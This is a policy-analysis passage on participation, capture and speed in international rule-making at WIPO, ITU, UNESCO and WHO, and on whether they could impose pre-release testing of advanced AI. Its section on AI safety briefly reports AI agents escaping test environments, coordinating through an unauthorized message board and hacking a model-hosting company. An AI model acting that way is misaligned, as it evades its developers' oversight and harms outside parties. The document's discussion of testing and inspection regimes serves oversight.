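Companies and their associations are a minority in most open consultations. *Non-communicable disease governance in the era of the sustainable development goals* counted 437 submissions to five WHO consultations on chronic disease and found that 21% came from the private sector, about half of them from the food industry. *Competing Frames in Global Health Governance* studied 159 statements on a UN declaration about the same diseases, of which 9 came from business. The private sector made 13 of the 123 oral statements at the first pandemic hearings. Industry had a larger share in WHO's alcohol consultations, where Leung and Casswell traced 43 of 189 submissions to industry in 2019 and 63 of 251 in 2020.

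The proportions reverse in bodies that meet year after year. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, admits business and consumer groups as observers on the same formal terms, but industry observers vastly outnumber consumer groups, according to Ayelet Berman's *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017). The ITU's study groups have a similar imbalance. A written comment takes a few days' work, whereas a seat in a standing body means paying a salary and air fares for years, so companies' advantage grows with the length of the process. Even so, the consumer side's view on labelling genetically modified food prevailed at Codex after members had argued for twenty years.

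Raw totals of submissions are therefore a poor guide to influence. They also count duplicates and submissions from linked organizations separately. *A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy* found that only 161 of the 189 submissions on alcohol in 2019 were unique. In the 2020 round, 21 submissions came from think tanks in a single free-market network.

Large consultations don't reliably change more text than small ones. UNESCO's experts rewrote much of their draft after hearing from about 1,800 people, while the 36,294 submissions on the pandemic treaty had few traceable effects on the text. In the 5G talks, ten studies and a few position papers helped move a binding limit by 19 decibels.

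Timing explains the difference better than size. UNESCO and WIPO each published a draft and asked for comments, so respondents could object to a sentence and the drafters could change it. WHO held its first pandemic hearings before a draft treaty existed, and its tobacco hearings before the first negotiating session. Without a draft to amend, speakers could mostly say whether they wanted a treaty, and governments already had their own positions on that. Consulting on a complete draft also has a drawback, because the drafters have already chosen its structure, as Indigenous participants complained at UNESCO.

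Who drafts the text also matters. UNESCO's experts served as individuals and could accept a good suggestion immediately, while a government delegate has to ask a ministry first. After the public consultation, the experts added a right to know about algorithmic decisions, but governments removed it when they took over the text.

The scoring method that Tallberg and colleagues use shows the difference between wide and deep access. They give each form of access up to four points for how much outsiders may do, plus up to four for how many outsiders qualify. They then multiply the sum by 1 if the access is permanent or 0.5 if it is temporary, and by 1.5 if a treaty guarantees it, 1 if members granted it by a formal decision, or 0.5 if staff did. UNESCO's online form would get roughly (3 + 4) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, since anyone could write in, but only once and only because staff allowed it. A company's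 seat at the ITU would get about (3 + 2) × 1 × 1.5 = 7.5. The seat scores more than four times as high on this rough scale, though few organizations can use it.

*Rethinking Participation in Global Governance* (Pauwelyn, Maggetti and colleagues, 2022), an edited book, tries to distinguish access from influence in about two decades of reforms in global finance and health. Its case studies pair a large developing country with a smaller one, such as Brazil with Argentina and China with Vietnam, so that the results would not depend on the size of the best-known countries. The reforms increased participation, but larger countries gained more than smaller ones, and in health a gap often remained between the right to take part and actually doing so. The book could not establish whether influence had also grown, because nobody can observe what the same negotiation would have produced without the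 reform.

They did find many instances in which newcomers seemed to affect a result, usually when they brought technical or political knowledge that the organization lacked. A review of the book in the *American Journal of International Law* concludes that groups seeking a hearing should stress their expertise more than their claim to represent the public. *Global Health diplomacy for noncommunicable diseases prevention and control* reports, for example, that delegates to the tobacco talks started with very unequal knowledge, and that an alliance of campaign groups narrowed the gap by supplying information. Both delegates and alliance members gave this account, and the delegates had less reason to exaggerate the alliance's usefulness.

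### When evidence moves an outcome

Evidence might change a result mainly where negotiators have agreed on what to measure, and how, before they see the findings. The 5G talks best support this hypothesis. Delegates had agreed on a tolerance for stray power and a way of modelling it, and rival teams that used the same assumptions reached similar limits, even when they worked for equipment makers.

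Companies behave differently when a consultation sets no standard for evidence. *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021) examined 26 food-industry submissions to four WHO consultations held between 2016 and 2018. The submissions made 114 factual claims against regulation or in favour of alternatives such as voluntary codes. Only 56 cited a source the researchers could identify. Those claims relied on 39 sources, of which two-thirds had industry funding or other links to industry and 16 had been externally peer reviewed. Six claims used research that was both independent and peer-reviewed, and the researchers judged that none represented it accurately. The study shows how little evidence a respondent needs to supply when nobody checks, but it did not apply the same test to campaign groups or governments, so it can't show that industry is worse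 than they are.

WHO's work also fits the hypothesis. Its graded guideline on digital health attached conditions where the evidence was weak, but its ungraded guidance on AI did not. In the 1996 database dispute, neither side had a measure, and time and politics determined the result.

Tobacco tax is the worst fit, because the World Bank's estimates were good and the article on tax was still weak. A finance ministry does not have to follow good estimates unless it has agreed to base its decision on them.

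The 1996 copyright talks are another exception, because telephone companies won protection there without measuring anything. A fact about how networks work can be enough to win a small concession.

Scientists had a measure of error for facial recognition, but they worked through ISO and IEC, not the ITU. Even the 5G case fits imperfectly, because the American government supported a limit that no study justified, and the final figures depended on which antenna assumption delegates accepted.

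The hypothesis therefore needs to be narrower. An agreed measure and method reduce the range of positions that a delegation can defend without embarrassment. Bargaining then settles a point within that range, which depends partly on which side must prove its case. Equipment makers benefited from an untested claim about their antennas because no rule required them to test it. The US regulator that examined heated tobacco instead put the burden of proof on the company.

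Agencies could improve the evidence for their next negotiation by checking what their last text achieved, but many do this only in part. In a 2018 survey described in OECD's *Developing a greater culture of evaluation of international instruments*, 28 of 36 international organizations reported some way of evaluating their texts, and the other 8 did no evaluation. Half of the 28 had a general requirement to evaluate. Organizations mostly evaluate whether governments use a text, which is easier to find out than whether it improved anything. They usually do this after adoption and less often estimate likely effects beforehand. Bodies that write technical standards evaluate most regularly, often reviewing each standard at least every five years.

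### What explains the speed

The non-binding texts took 14 to 24 months and the binding ones 42 to 84, but legal force explains only part of the difference. WIPO's talks on AI are non-binding and have produced no rule in seven years. The 5G limits are binding, and they took four years because that is the interval between the two conferences. Delegates who must get a treaty ratified at home negotiate more carefully, but the calendar and the consequences of failure also matter.

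Commercial interests can speed up talks or slow them down. Mobile operators and equipment makers had a lot of money at stake in the 5G decision and wanted one worldwide rule, which pushed delegates towards a deal. Talks slow down when a rich participant loses little if they collapse. In the database talks, the American companies that reuse data were content with no treaty. Drug companies would like faster access to pathogens, but they can also do without a system that obliges them to reserve vaccines for WHO.

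Deadlines tend to have more force when missing one means a long wait. UNESCO's General Conference meets every two years, and radio conferences are about four years apart. The prospect of a long wait gave the chair at UNESCO grounds to limit amendments in 2021. The World Health Assembly meets every year and can grant more time, as it has done twice in the pandemic talks. WIPO's date for a conference on broadcasting was only conditional, and it passed without effect.

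Negotiators can also finish sooner by attempting less. The 1996 conference left databases for later, the tobacco convention left details to protocols, and WIPO's members settled for a modest duty of disclosure on genetic resources. The pandemic negotiators did the same when they moved pathogen-sharing into an annex, but this sped up only the treaty's adoption, because countries cannot sign it until the annex is agreed.

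Having a single author write the draft helped in several cases. Liedes wrote the 1996 drafts, the chairman of the tobacco talks replaced a failing text with one of his own, and Goss did the same for genetic resources. One person can drop the bracketed alternatives that each delegation feels obliged to defend. This does not always lead to agreement. In the pandemic talks, the Bureau has been writing drafts since 2022, and delegates still disagree about the central bargain.

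After adoption, how soon an agreement takes effect depends mostly on how governments consent to it. WIPO's 1996 treaties took more than five years to enter into force because thirty states had to join first. The 5G limits took effect internationally after 13 months, since revisions of the Radio Regulations start on a date that the conference sets. The changes to WHO's health regulations that took effect in May 2024 bound every government that had not objected by a deadline. But countries can be slow to apply rules that are already in force. American regulators took almost as long to apply the 5G limits as the 1996 treaties took to enter into force.

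### Routes to capture

Berman distinguishes ways a narrow group can gain control of international rule-making without breaking any law. Under information capture, officials depend on an industry for knowledge they can't get elsewhere. Under representational capture, they hear mostly from one side. In *Between Participation and Capture in International Rule-Making* (2021), an article about WHO's rules for dealing with outside bodies, she adds resource capture, in which the group gains control through money.

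Fees and travel lead to lopsided representation, and not only at the ITU. Berman describes how drug regulators from the United States, Europe and Japan wrote joint standards with trade associations of companies that develop patented drugs. Regulators later applied the standards to generic copies too, which raised costs for manufacturers that had not been represented. Experts agree, she writes, that generics do not need these requirements. The standards gave the companies that were represented an advantage over their competitors without any need for bribery.

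Online meetings remove the air fare but not the cost of staff, and attendance at UNESCO's online talks fell once the detailed work began. Short deadlines similarly limit written comments. WHO's 2019 consultation on alcohol was open for 12 days, and its 2017 consultation on a tool for managing conflicts of interest in nutrition policy, the subject of *Towards Preventing and Managing Conflict of Interest in Nutrition Policy?*, was open for 19. A trade association with a policy department can reply in that time, but a health ministry with three people working on chronic disease may not be able to.

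**Selection** gives the secretariat influence before anyone submits anything. OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) surveyed fifty international organizations, and Berman reports that most of them choose which outside groups may take part in their rule-making. WHO's manual leaves the form of consultations and hearings to be decided case by case. Health Policy Watch reported that governments discussed the list of outside participants in the pandemic talks behind closed doors. Some selection is necessary because a panel of 24 can't include everybody, but it is most dangerous when the same people advise several agencies, as some did on AI.

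Payments to experts are the cruder version of this problem. Berman recalls that during the swine flu pandemic, critics accused WHO of using scientists who had taken money from companies that stood to gain from its guidance, and of not publishing the conflicts. An outsider can't judge this charge without the scientists' declarations of interest, just as WHO's tobacco inquiry could not settle the Vettorazzi case without fuller records.

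Donor funding affects which subjects an agency can work on. ICLE, an American think tank that criticizes WHO, puts voluntary contributions at about 84% of WHO's budget for 2023 and 2024, most of them reserved for purposes the donors chose. A donor can influence an agency's work without changing a guideline's text, by funding one programme and leaving another without staff. Comparing drafts is the best method for detecting industry capture, but it would miss this kind of influence. The countries that paid for UNESCO's negotiations left no visible mark on the text, but the record does not cover projects that staff dropped for lack of a sponsor.

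**Closed documents** make the other routes harder to detect. WHO published no minutes of its 2021 online meeting with the alcohol industry. In its 2020 consultation on alcohol, it asked respondents to declare commercial interests but did not publish the answers. Leung and Casswell therefore had to look up each organization, and could not establish who was behind 23 of the 251 submissions. They also found organizations with known tobacco links among the respondents in both rounds, although WHO's rules forbid engagement with the tobacco industry.

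Researchers disagree about the remedy. Leung and Casswell want stronger safeguards against the alcohol industry and think WHO has failed to apply the ones it has. Durkee (2017), in *Industry Lobbying and Interest Blind Access Norms at International Organizations*, observes that most international organizations admit business and public-interest groups on equal terms. She thinks a strict division like WHO's would waste useful information, and prefers registration and disclosure for everyone. Disclosure is the better general rule because companies know things that regulators need, as the 5G talks showed, but it works only if staff check and publish the disclosures. Exclusion is justified where an industry has a documented history of deceiving the agency, and tobacco companies' own files document theirs.

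OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* lists engaging groups with opposing interests among its remedies. The ITU cases support this remedy most clearly, since New IP faced informed opponents in the study groups and the facial recognition standards did not.

None of these measures covers lobbying inside a government. Nikos-Rose (2022), in *Industry lobbying on WHO overshadowing public health policy, researchers suggest*, reports research from the University of California, Davis on companies that lobby the United States over its policy towards WHO, including makers of infant formula, processed food, alcohol, medicines and video games. If such lobbying works, the record in Geneva shows only an American position. Private conversations leave even less of a record. *What Generates Attention to Health in Trade Policy-Making?*, a study of Australia's part in trans-Pacific trade talks, reports that people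 who had tried to influence the negotiators valued talking to them in corridors. Public-interest advocates found these conversations more open when Australia's interests matched their own.

The tobacco case looks the worst of the eight partly because American lawsuits made the companies' files public. Nobody has comparable files from the copyright owners of 1996, the equipment makers of 2019 or the drug companies in the pandemic talks.

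## Could these agencies set rules on advanced AI safety?

None of the eight cases dealt with the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which might help an attacker build a weapon or act outside their developers' control. Governments have begun to discuss those dangers at the UN, but mostly in its political bodies. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier. The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems. As the session opened, the UN's scientific panel on AI had described how AI agents built by OpenAI got out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

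### What a safety rule would need

An agency can regulate only what its members have asked it to. To regulate advanced AI, it would also need evidence that a handful of companies hold. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July discussion in which policy specialists complained that outsiders see little of how the leading developers reduce risks internally. Outsiders mostly see the companies' published safety frameworks and model cards, the descriptions released with each model. The agency would also need its own testers, because developers choose which of their results to report.

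The agencies would have to adopt the rule while it still fitted the technology, and its drafters would need protection from capture. The states with the most computing power would also have to take part. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN panel's figures, so a treaty without the United States would miss most of that capacity. Finally, inspectors would have to be able to check compliance, which includes confirming that the model on sale is the one that was tested, because a developer can train a model further after the test.

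| Need | WIPO | ITU | UNESCO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None for safety | AI in telecommunications | Ethics of science, broadly | Health uses |
| Access to company evidence | Voluntary, on copyright tools | Voluntary, from member companies | None beyond consultations | Voluntary, on medical products |
| People able to test models | No | Members' engineers, not staff | No | Medical evaluators only |
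| Speed | Five years or more for a treaty | About two years for a standard | Two years at best | Months for advice, years for a treaty |
| Protection against capture | Public comments, but private expert meetings | Weak, since companies write the drafts | Fair for companies, weaker for staff interests | The strictest rules of the four |
| United States and China | Both members | Both members | United States leaves at the end of 2026 | United States left in January 2026 |
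| Verification | None | Left to national regulators | Governments report on themselves | Mostly governments reporting on themselves |

WIPO lacks the mandate to set rules on advanced AI safety, so its other scores hardly matter. It could still help protect trade secrets, which are part of its field. Outside testers would see these secrets, and companies will resist any testing rule that doesn't protect them.

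The ITU has more of what it would need to set rules on advanced AI safety than the other three agencies. Engineers from technology companies already sit in its study groups, both leading AI powers are members, and its security group is working on standards for AI agents. According to Tanner and colleagues, it also held a workshop on AI testing in July 2026 that built on its multimedia group's benchmarking work. But its members have kept its AI mandate close to communications technology, most recently in Doha. Companies in the study groups could also write the tests that their own systems would have to pass.

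UNESCO has the widest mandate, because almost any danger from a new technology raises an ethical question. In its 2021 recommendation, it called for standards with measurable levels of safety. Five years later, it has no laboratory to measure them, and governments face no penalty for ignoring the recommendation.

Of these agencies, WHO has the strongest legal powers and the most developed rules on conflicts of interest. But it deals only with health, and it does not include the United States, where most developers of advanced AI are based.

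### The panel and the Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies outside the agencies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN received more than 2,600 candidacies through an open call, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It added that policymakers need scientific evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, acting may no longer be useful.

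The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. Separating evidence from recommendations is sensible, and WHO's ungraded AI guidance did not do it, but it leaves governments without a proposal to debate. In an article that Tanner and colleagues list, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argue that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

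The panel can work quickly. In September it published a short thematic brief on the July break-out by OpenAI's agents, and it plans more briefs between its annual reports. But its job is to assess evidence, and the UN's description of its work mentions no power to test a model or demand a company's data.

The Dialogue began with a consultation. Meetings started in January 2026, and on 18 March the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, asked for written views, according to South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). More than 1,500 submissions arrived, about six times as many as WIPO received in 2020.

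The questionnaire set a 300-word limit on answers to several questions, which is enough to state a priority but not to present a test result, so the consultation was bound to collect opinions. The CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global South Alliance (2026) complained that companies deploy models without clear red lines, and warned of "ethics dumping", the use of experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. The OECD (2026) offered its own data on AI research, investment and incidents as a shared starting point.

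The most informative result was that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Putting capacity-building first is reasonable for a country with few computers and no AI developer, but governments have to approve any safety rule, and their ranking suggests that a text negotiated by all 193 UN members would be mostly about access.

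The Geneva session on 6 and 7 July 2026 supports this. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200, from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. It suggests that access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

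The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the divide between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for cooperation, because no single government or company can govern AI alone

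The list does not cover who should test a model or what should happen if it fails. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (de Mooij, 2026) reports that its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are meant to work towards common understandings on priorities. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as annual, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that its current mandate covers no session after that one.

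The ITU and UNESCO share the Dialogue's secretariat with two offices of the UN itself, and they coordinated its first session. In their opening statements, the heads of both agencies kept to their own fields. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU spoke of the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and Khaled El-Enany of UNESCO spoke of cultural and linguistic diversity. Organizing the meeting gives the two agencies contacts and some influence over the programme, but no authority over AI developers.

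### Washington and Beijing

The United States has repeatedly rejected international rules on AI. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). It stayed away from the Dialogue's launch that month (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*), although Microsoft and Meta took part. It sent a working-level speaker to Geneva in July 2026. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

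The withdrawals from WHO and UNESCO fit this attitude, though AI was not their main cause. From January 2027 they will leave the United States in only two of the four agencies, WIPO and the ITU, which have the narrowest mandates on AI.

The US government does act on AI safety at home. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order is voluntary, rules out licensing and doesn't directly mention testing. Separately, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

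China supports a UN role. Its vice foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). China has also sided with developing countries that don't want AI rules to become, in a phrase CSIS quotes, "a game of the club of wealthy nations". At the same time, it is building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai in July 2026. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought the organization was more for show than a source of firm commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones.

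China risks little by supporting the UN as long as the United States blocks binding rules. Beijing has not had to decide whether to let foreign testers examine a Chinese model.

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on something narrower. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, due in November. The two statements use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House calling it "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calling it AI. Still, a working channel between the two countries, which have 90% of the largest machines, may do more for safety in 2027 than a recommendation from an agency that one of them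 has left.

### A duty to test before release

Suppose that in December 2026 a government proposes the same rule to all four agencies. The rule would bar developers from releasing a model above a set capability level until an independent team has tested it for dangerous abilities and sent the results to a regulator.

The drafters need a threshold, and one candidate is the time horizon used by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on largely software tasks and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the drafters chose 40 hours, the leading models would pass it in about two months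 at that rate.

At **WIPO** the proposal stops at the first step, because the members would have to treat testing models for dangerous abilities as a question of intellectual property. Even if they agreed, and worked as fast as they did on the 1996 treaties, they would adopt a text in about 2032.

The **ITU** could set rules through a voluntary standard or a binding treaty. A company or government could submit a test method to the security or multimedia study group, which might approve it as a standard in about two years, but nobody would have to use it. The Doha conference does not seem to have called for a treaty, and the next regular chance to amend the union's founding treaties comes in 2030. Even then, members would have to extend a telecommunications treaty to cover AI models that have no special connection to networks.

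**UNESCO** has the most predictable calendar. Its General Conference next meets in late 2027 and could decide then to prepare a recommendation or convention on advanced AI safety. It would vote on the text in 2029, unless two-thirds of the delegates agreed to suspend the rules and vote sooner. A recommendation would not be binding, and the United States would not take part in negotiating a convention.

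**WHO** has the most interesting route. Its Assembly can make regulations against the international spread of disease, which bind members that don't opt out. A lawyer could argue that this power covers requiring tests of whether an AI model helps people make a dangerous virus. The founders were thinking of quarantine, and many governments would call this reading a stretch, but the wording might allow it. If the Assembly asked for a draft in May 2027, adopted it a year later, and gave governments the same two years it gave them for the health regulations that took effect in 2024, the testing duty would bind in May 2030. It would cover only biological dangers and would not apply to American developers.

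| Route | Earliest adoption | Doublings of task length by then | What it could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO regulations | May 2028 (binding about May 2030) | 4.7 (11.4) | Tests for help with dangerous pathogens |
| ITU standard | About December 2028 | 6.7 | Nothing, but it could define a test method |
| UNESCO recommendation or convention | Late 2029 | 9.7 | Tests in general, if states chose to join a convention |
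| ITU treaty amendment | Late 2030 | 13 | Tests of AI used in telecommunications |
| WIPO treaty | About 2032 | 17 | Outside the mandate |

The third column divides the number of months from December 2026 by 3.6, the doubling time in months. UNESCO's AI recommendation took 24 months, enough for 6.7 doublings, or growth of about 100 times. If the rate held, a horizon of 27 hours at the start of such a process would be about 2,700 hours at the end, well over a year of full-time work. The UN panel estimates a slower rate of one doubling every four to seven months, which would mean growth of 11 to 64 times over two years.

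The later rows are not forecasts, because the trend may change and METR's own title says that the measurements are getting harder to make. But even at the slow end of the panel's range, a fixed threshold would be useless before the delegates had voted on it, because every new model would exceed it, along with many old and harmless ones.

The treaty can require testing before release without specifying a number, such as 40 hours, that will go out of date. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. It presumes such risk above a set amount of training computation, and the European Commission can change that figure without reopening the law. An agency could likewise adopt a short general duty and leave the threshold and the tests to a technical committee that meets every few weeks. The committee would then make the real decisions,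 so the fight over capture would move there too.

However, a committee cannot make up for a late start, because models released between now and 2029 would be subject to whatever rules national governments had at the time.

### Three places to start

The main argument for using the existing agencies is that they already have members, staff and rules of procedure, so governments could skip the years it takes to negotiate a founding treaty. They also give a vote to countries that will be affected by AI but won't build it. De Mooij, who makes a similar case for the Dialogue, also recognizes that universal membership makes a UN process legitimate but makes it hard for countries to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. Any safety rules they agree on are likely to be weak, because governments rank capacity-building above safety and the United States is outside two of the agencies.

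The strongest case for the agencies gives them a smaller role. One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor, coordinating existing bodies instead of writing new frameworks. The ITU could publish a common format for reporting AI incidents, and WHO could say which tests a medical chatbot should pass. Both would be useful, but neither would set rules on advanced AI safety, because somebody else would still have to decide whether a dangerous model may go on sale.

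Others want **a new body**. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed calls from some states for one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, ThePrint reported. The climate panel assesses published science and makes no rules. The aviation organization sets standards that a country must follow unless it formally notifies the organization that its own practices differ. The atomic agency sends inspectors. The UN has since set up a body like the climate panel, and people who now ask for a stronger one usually want inspectors.

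Pressure for binding law grew in September 2026, when AI company leaders publicly called for a coordinated slowdown. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the leaders' warnings require urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026) add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit how frontier models are developed and released in ways that inspectors and independent auditors can verify.

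The main weakness of the analogy with nuclear inspection is that inspectors can weigh uranium, but a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, much like the virus sequences in the pandemic talks. Inspectors could still start with the data centres. Training a frontier model takes a very large one, which is hard to hide, and two countries hold most of the biggest. Counting chips can show that a company trained something large, but not what the model can do, so the body would also need testers with access to the models themselves.

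It would also need the support of both powers. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted it. Three and a half years was quick for a Cold War treaty, but at METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about twelve times in that period. The process has not begun for AI, because one of the two governments that must agree describes the idea as a globalist scheme.

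The third option is to begin with **national law and small groups of states**. Governments that have jurisdiction over developers can act in days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. No UN agency can do this. US states are also working out details that a treaty would need. California's law requires reports in four categories of risk, and New York has coordinated with California on what counts as an AI incident.

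Small agreements could grow out of such work. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US–China talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice on shared problems such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, and to exclude export controls. They also want each delegation to include technical experts, since the 2024 talks in Geneva stalled. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that those were the last official AI talks between the two countries for more than two years, and also favours practical cooperation alongside competition. One obstacle is that neither side has an obvious person to send. The Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that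 Beijing also lacks an empowered evaluator.

Most of the world would have no say in this. The June shutdown affected users everywhere, and many of the countries that signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, now want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. National governments also weaken their rules when they fear falling behind. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

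Countries without AI developers can still refuse to let a company sell a model until it shows a test report from a laboratory they trust, much as Knowledge Ecology International wants health regulators to do with vaccine contracts. If several countries with large markets required the same report, developers would probably produce it once for all of them. Restricting sales doesn't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

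National law looks like the right place to start, mainly because it is the only one of the three options that already has power over developers. A new body could come later, once two or three national testing centres trust one another's results. In the meantime, the agencies' best contribution is probably a shared vocabulary and test formats that national laws can cite.

### Whether to keep AI companies out

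The tobacco treaty suggests that a simple way to prevent industry capture is to keep companies away from the people writing the rules. The UN has mostly done the opposite with AI. In July 2026 the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's stated priority is bringing people online, so it isn't drafting safety rules, but it gives those companies regular access to heads of state that no campaign group on the same subject has.

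*AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that the risks now call for global government action, not self-regulation by companies. They may well mean it, but that doesn't settle who should write the rules. A testing requirement would cost their companies less than it would cost a small rival, because they already employ large testing teams. Philip Morris also once backed a "sensible" tobacco convention.

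Excluding AI developers entirely would do more damage than excluding tobacco companies did. Epidemiologists could count lung cancers without help from cigarette makers, but nobody outside an AI company can study a model the company hasn't released, and the break-outs of 2026 happened during the companies' own testing. A rule-maker that refused to meet developers would have to base its rules on older, public models. AI also has no equivalent yet to the record of deception that justified Article 5.3, though the tobacco record became public only because courts forced companies to release their files.

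The useful part of the tobacco model is that it separates providing evidence from drafting rules. Companies would have to hand over test results and incident reports and give access to unreleased models, but they would have no part in officials' decisions about where to set the threshold or whether a model has passed. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize also suggested distinguishing what a company should publish from what it should show only to evaluators. That would answer many objections about trade secrets and about publishing instructions for misuse.

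The rule also needs a default, which the 5G talks lacked, for when data is missing. A regulator could treat any model as above the threshold until its developer supplies evidence that it isn't, which would give developers a reason to share their data.

Staffing would remain difficult because people who know how to test a frontier model have often worked for one of the companies, hope to, or depend on them for access. An agency that barred everyone with such ties might have hardly anyone left to hire, but without any restrictions it could repeat the Vettorazzi affair. It would have to publish its testers' ties, keep them away from models built by their former employers, and pay them well enough that they did not need to work for the companies afterward.
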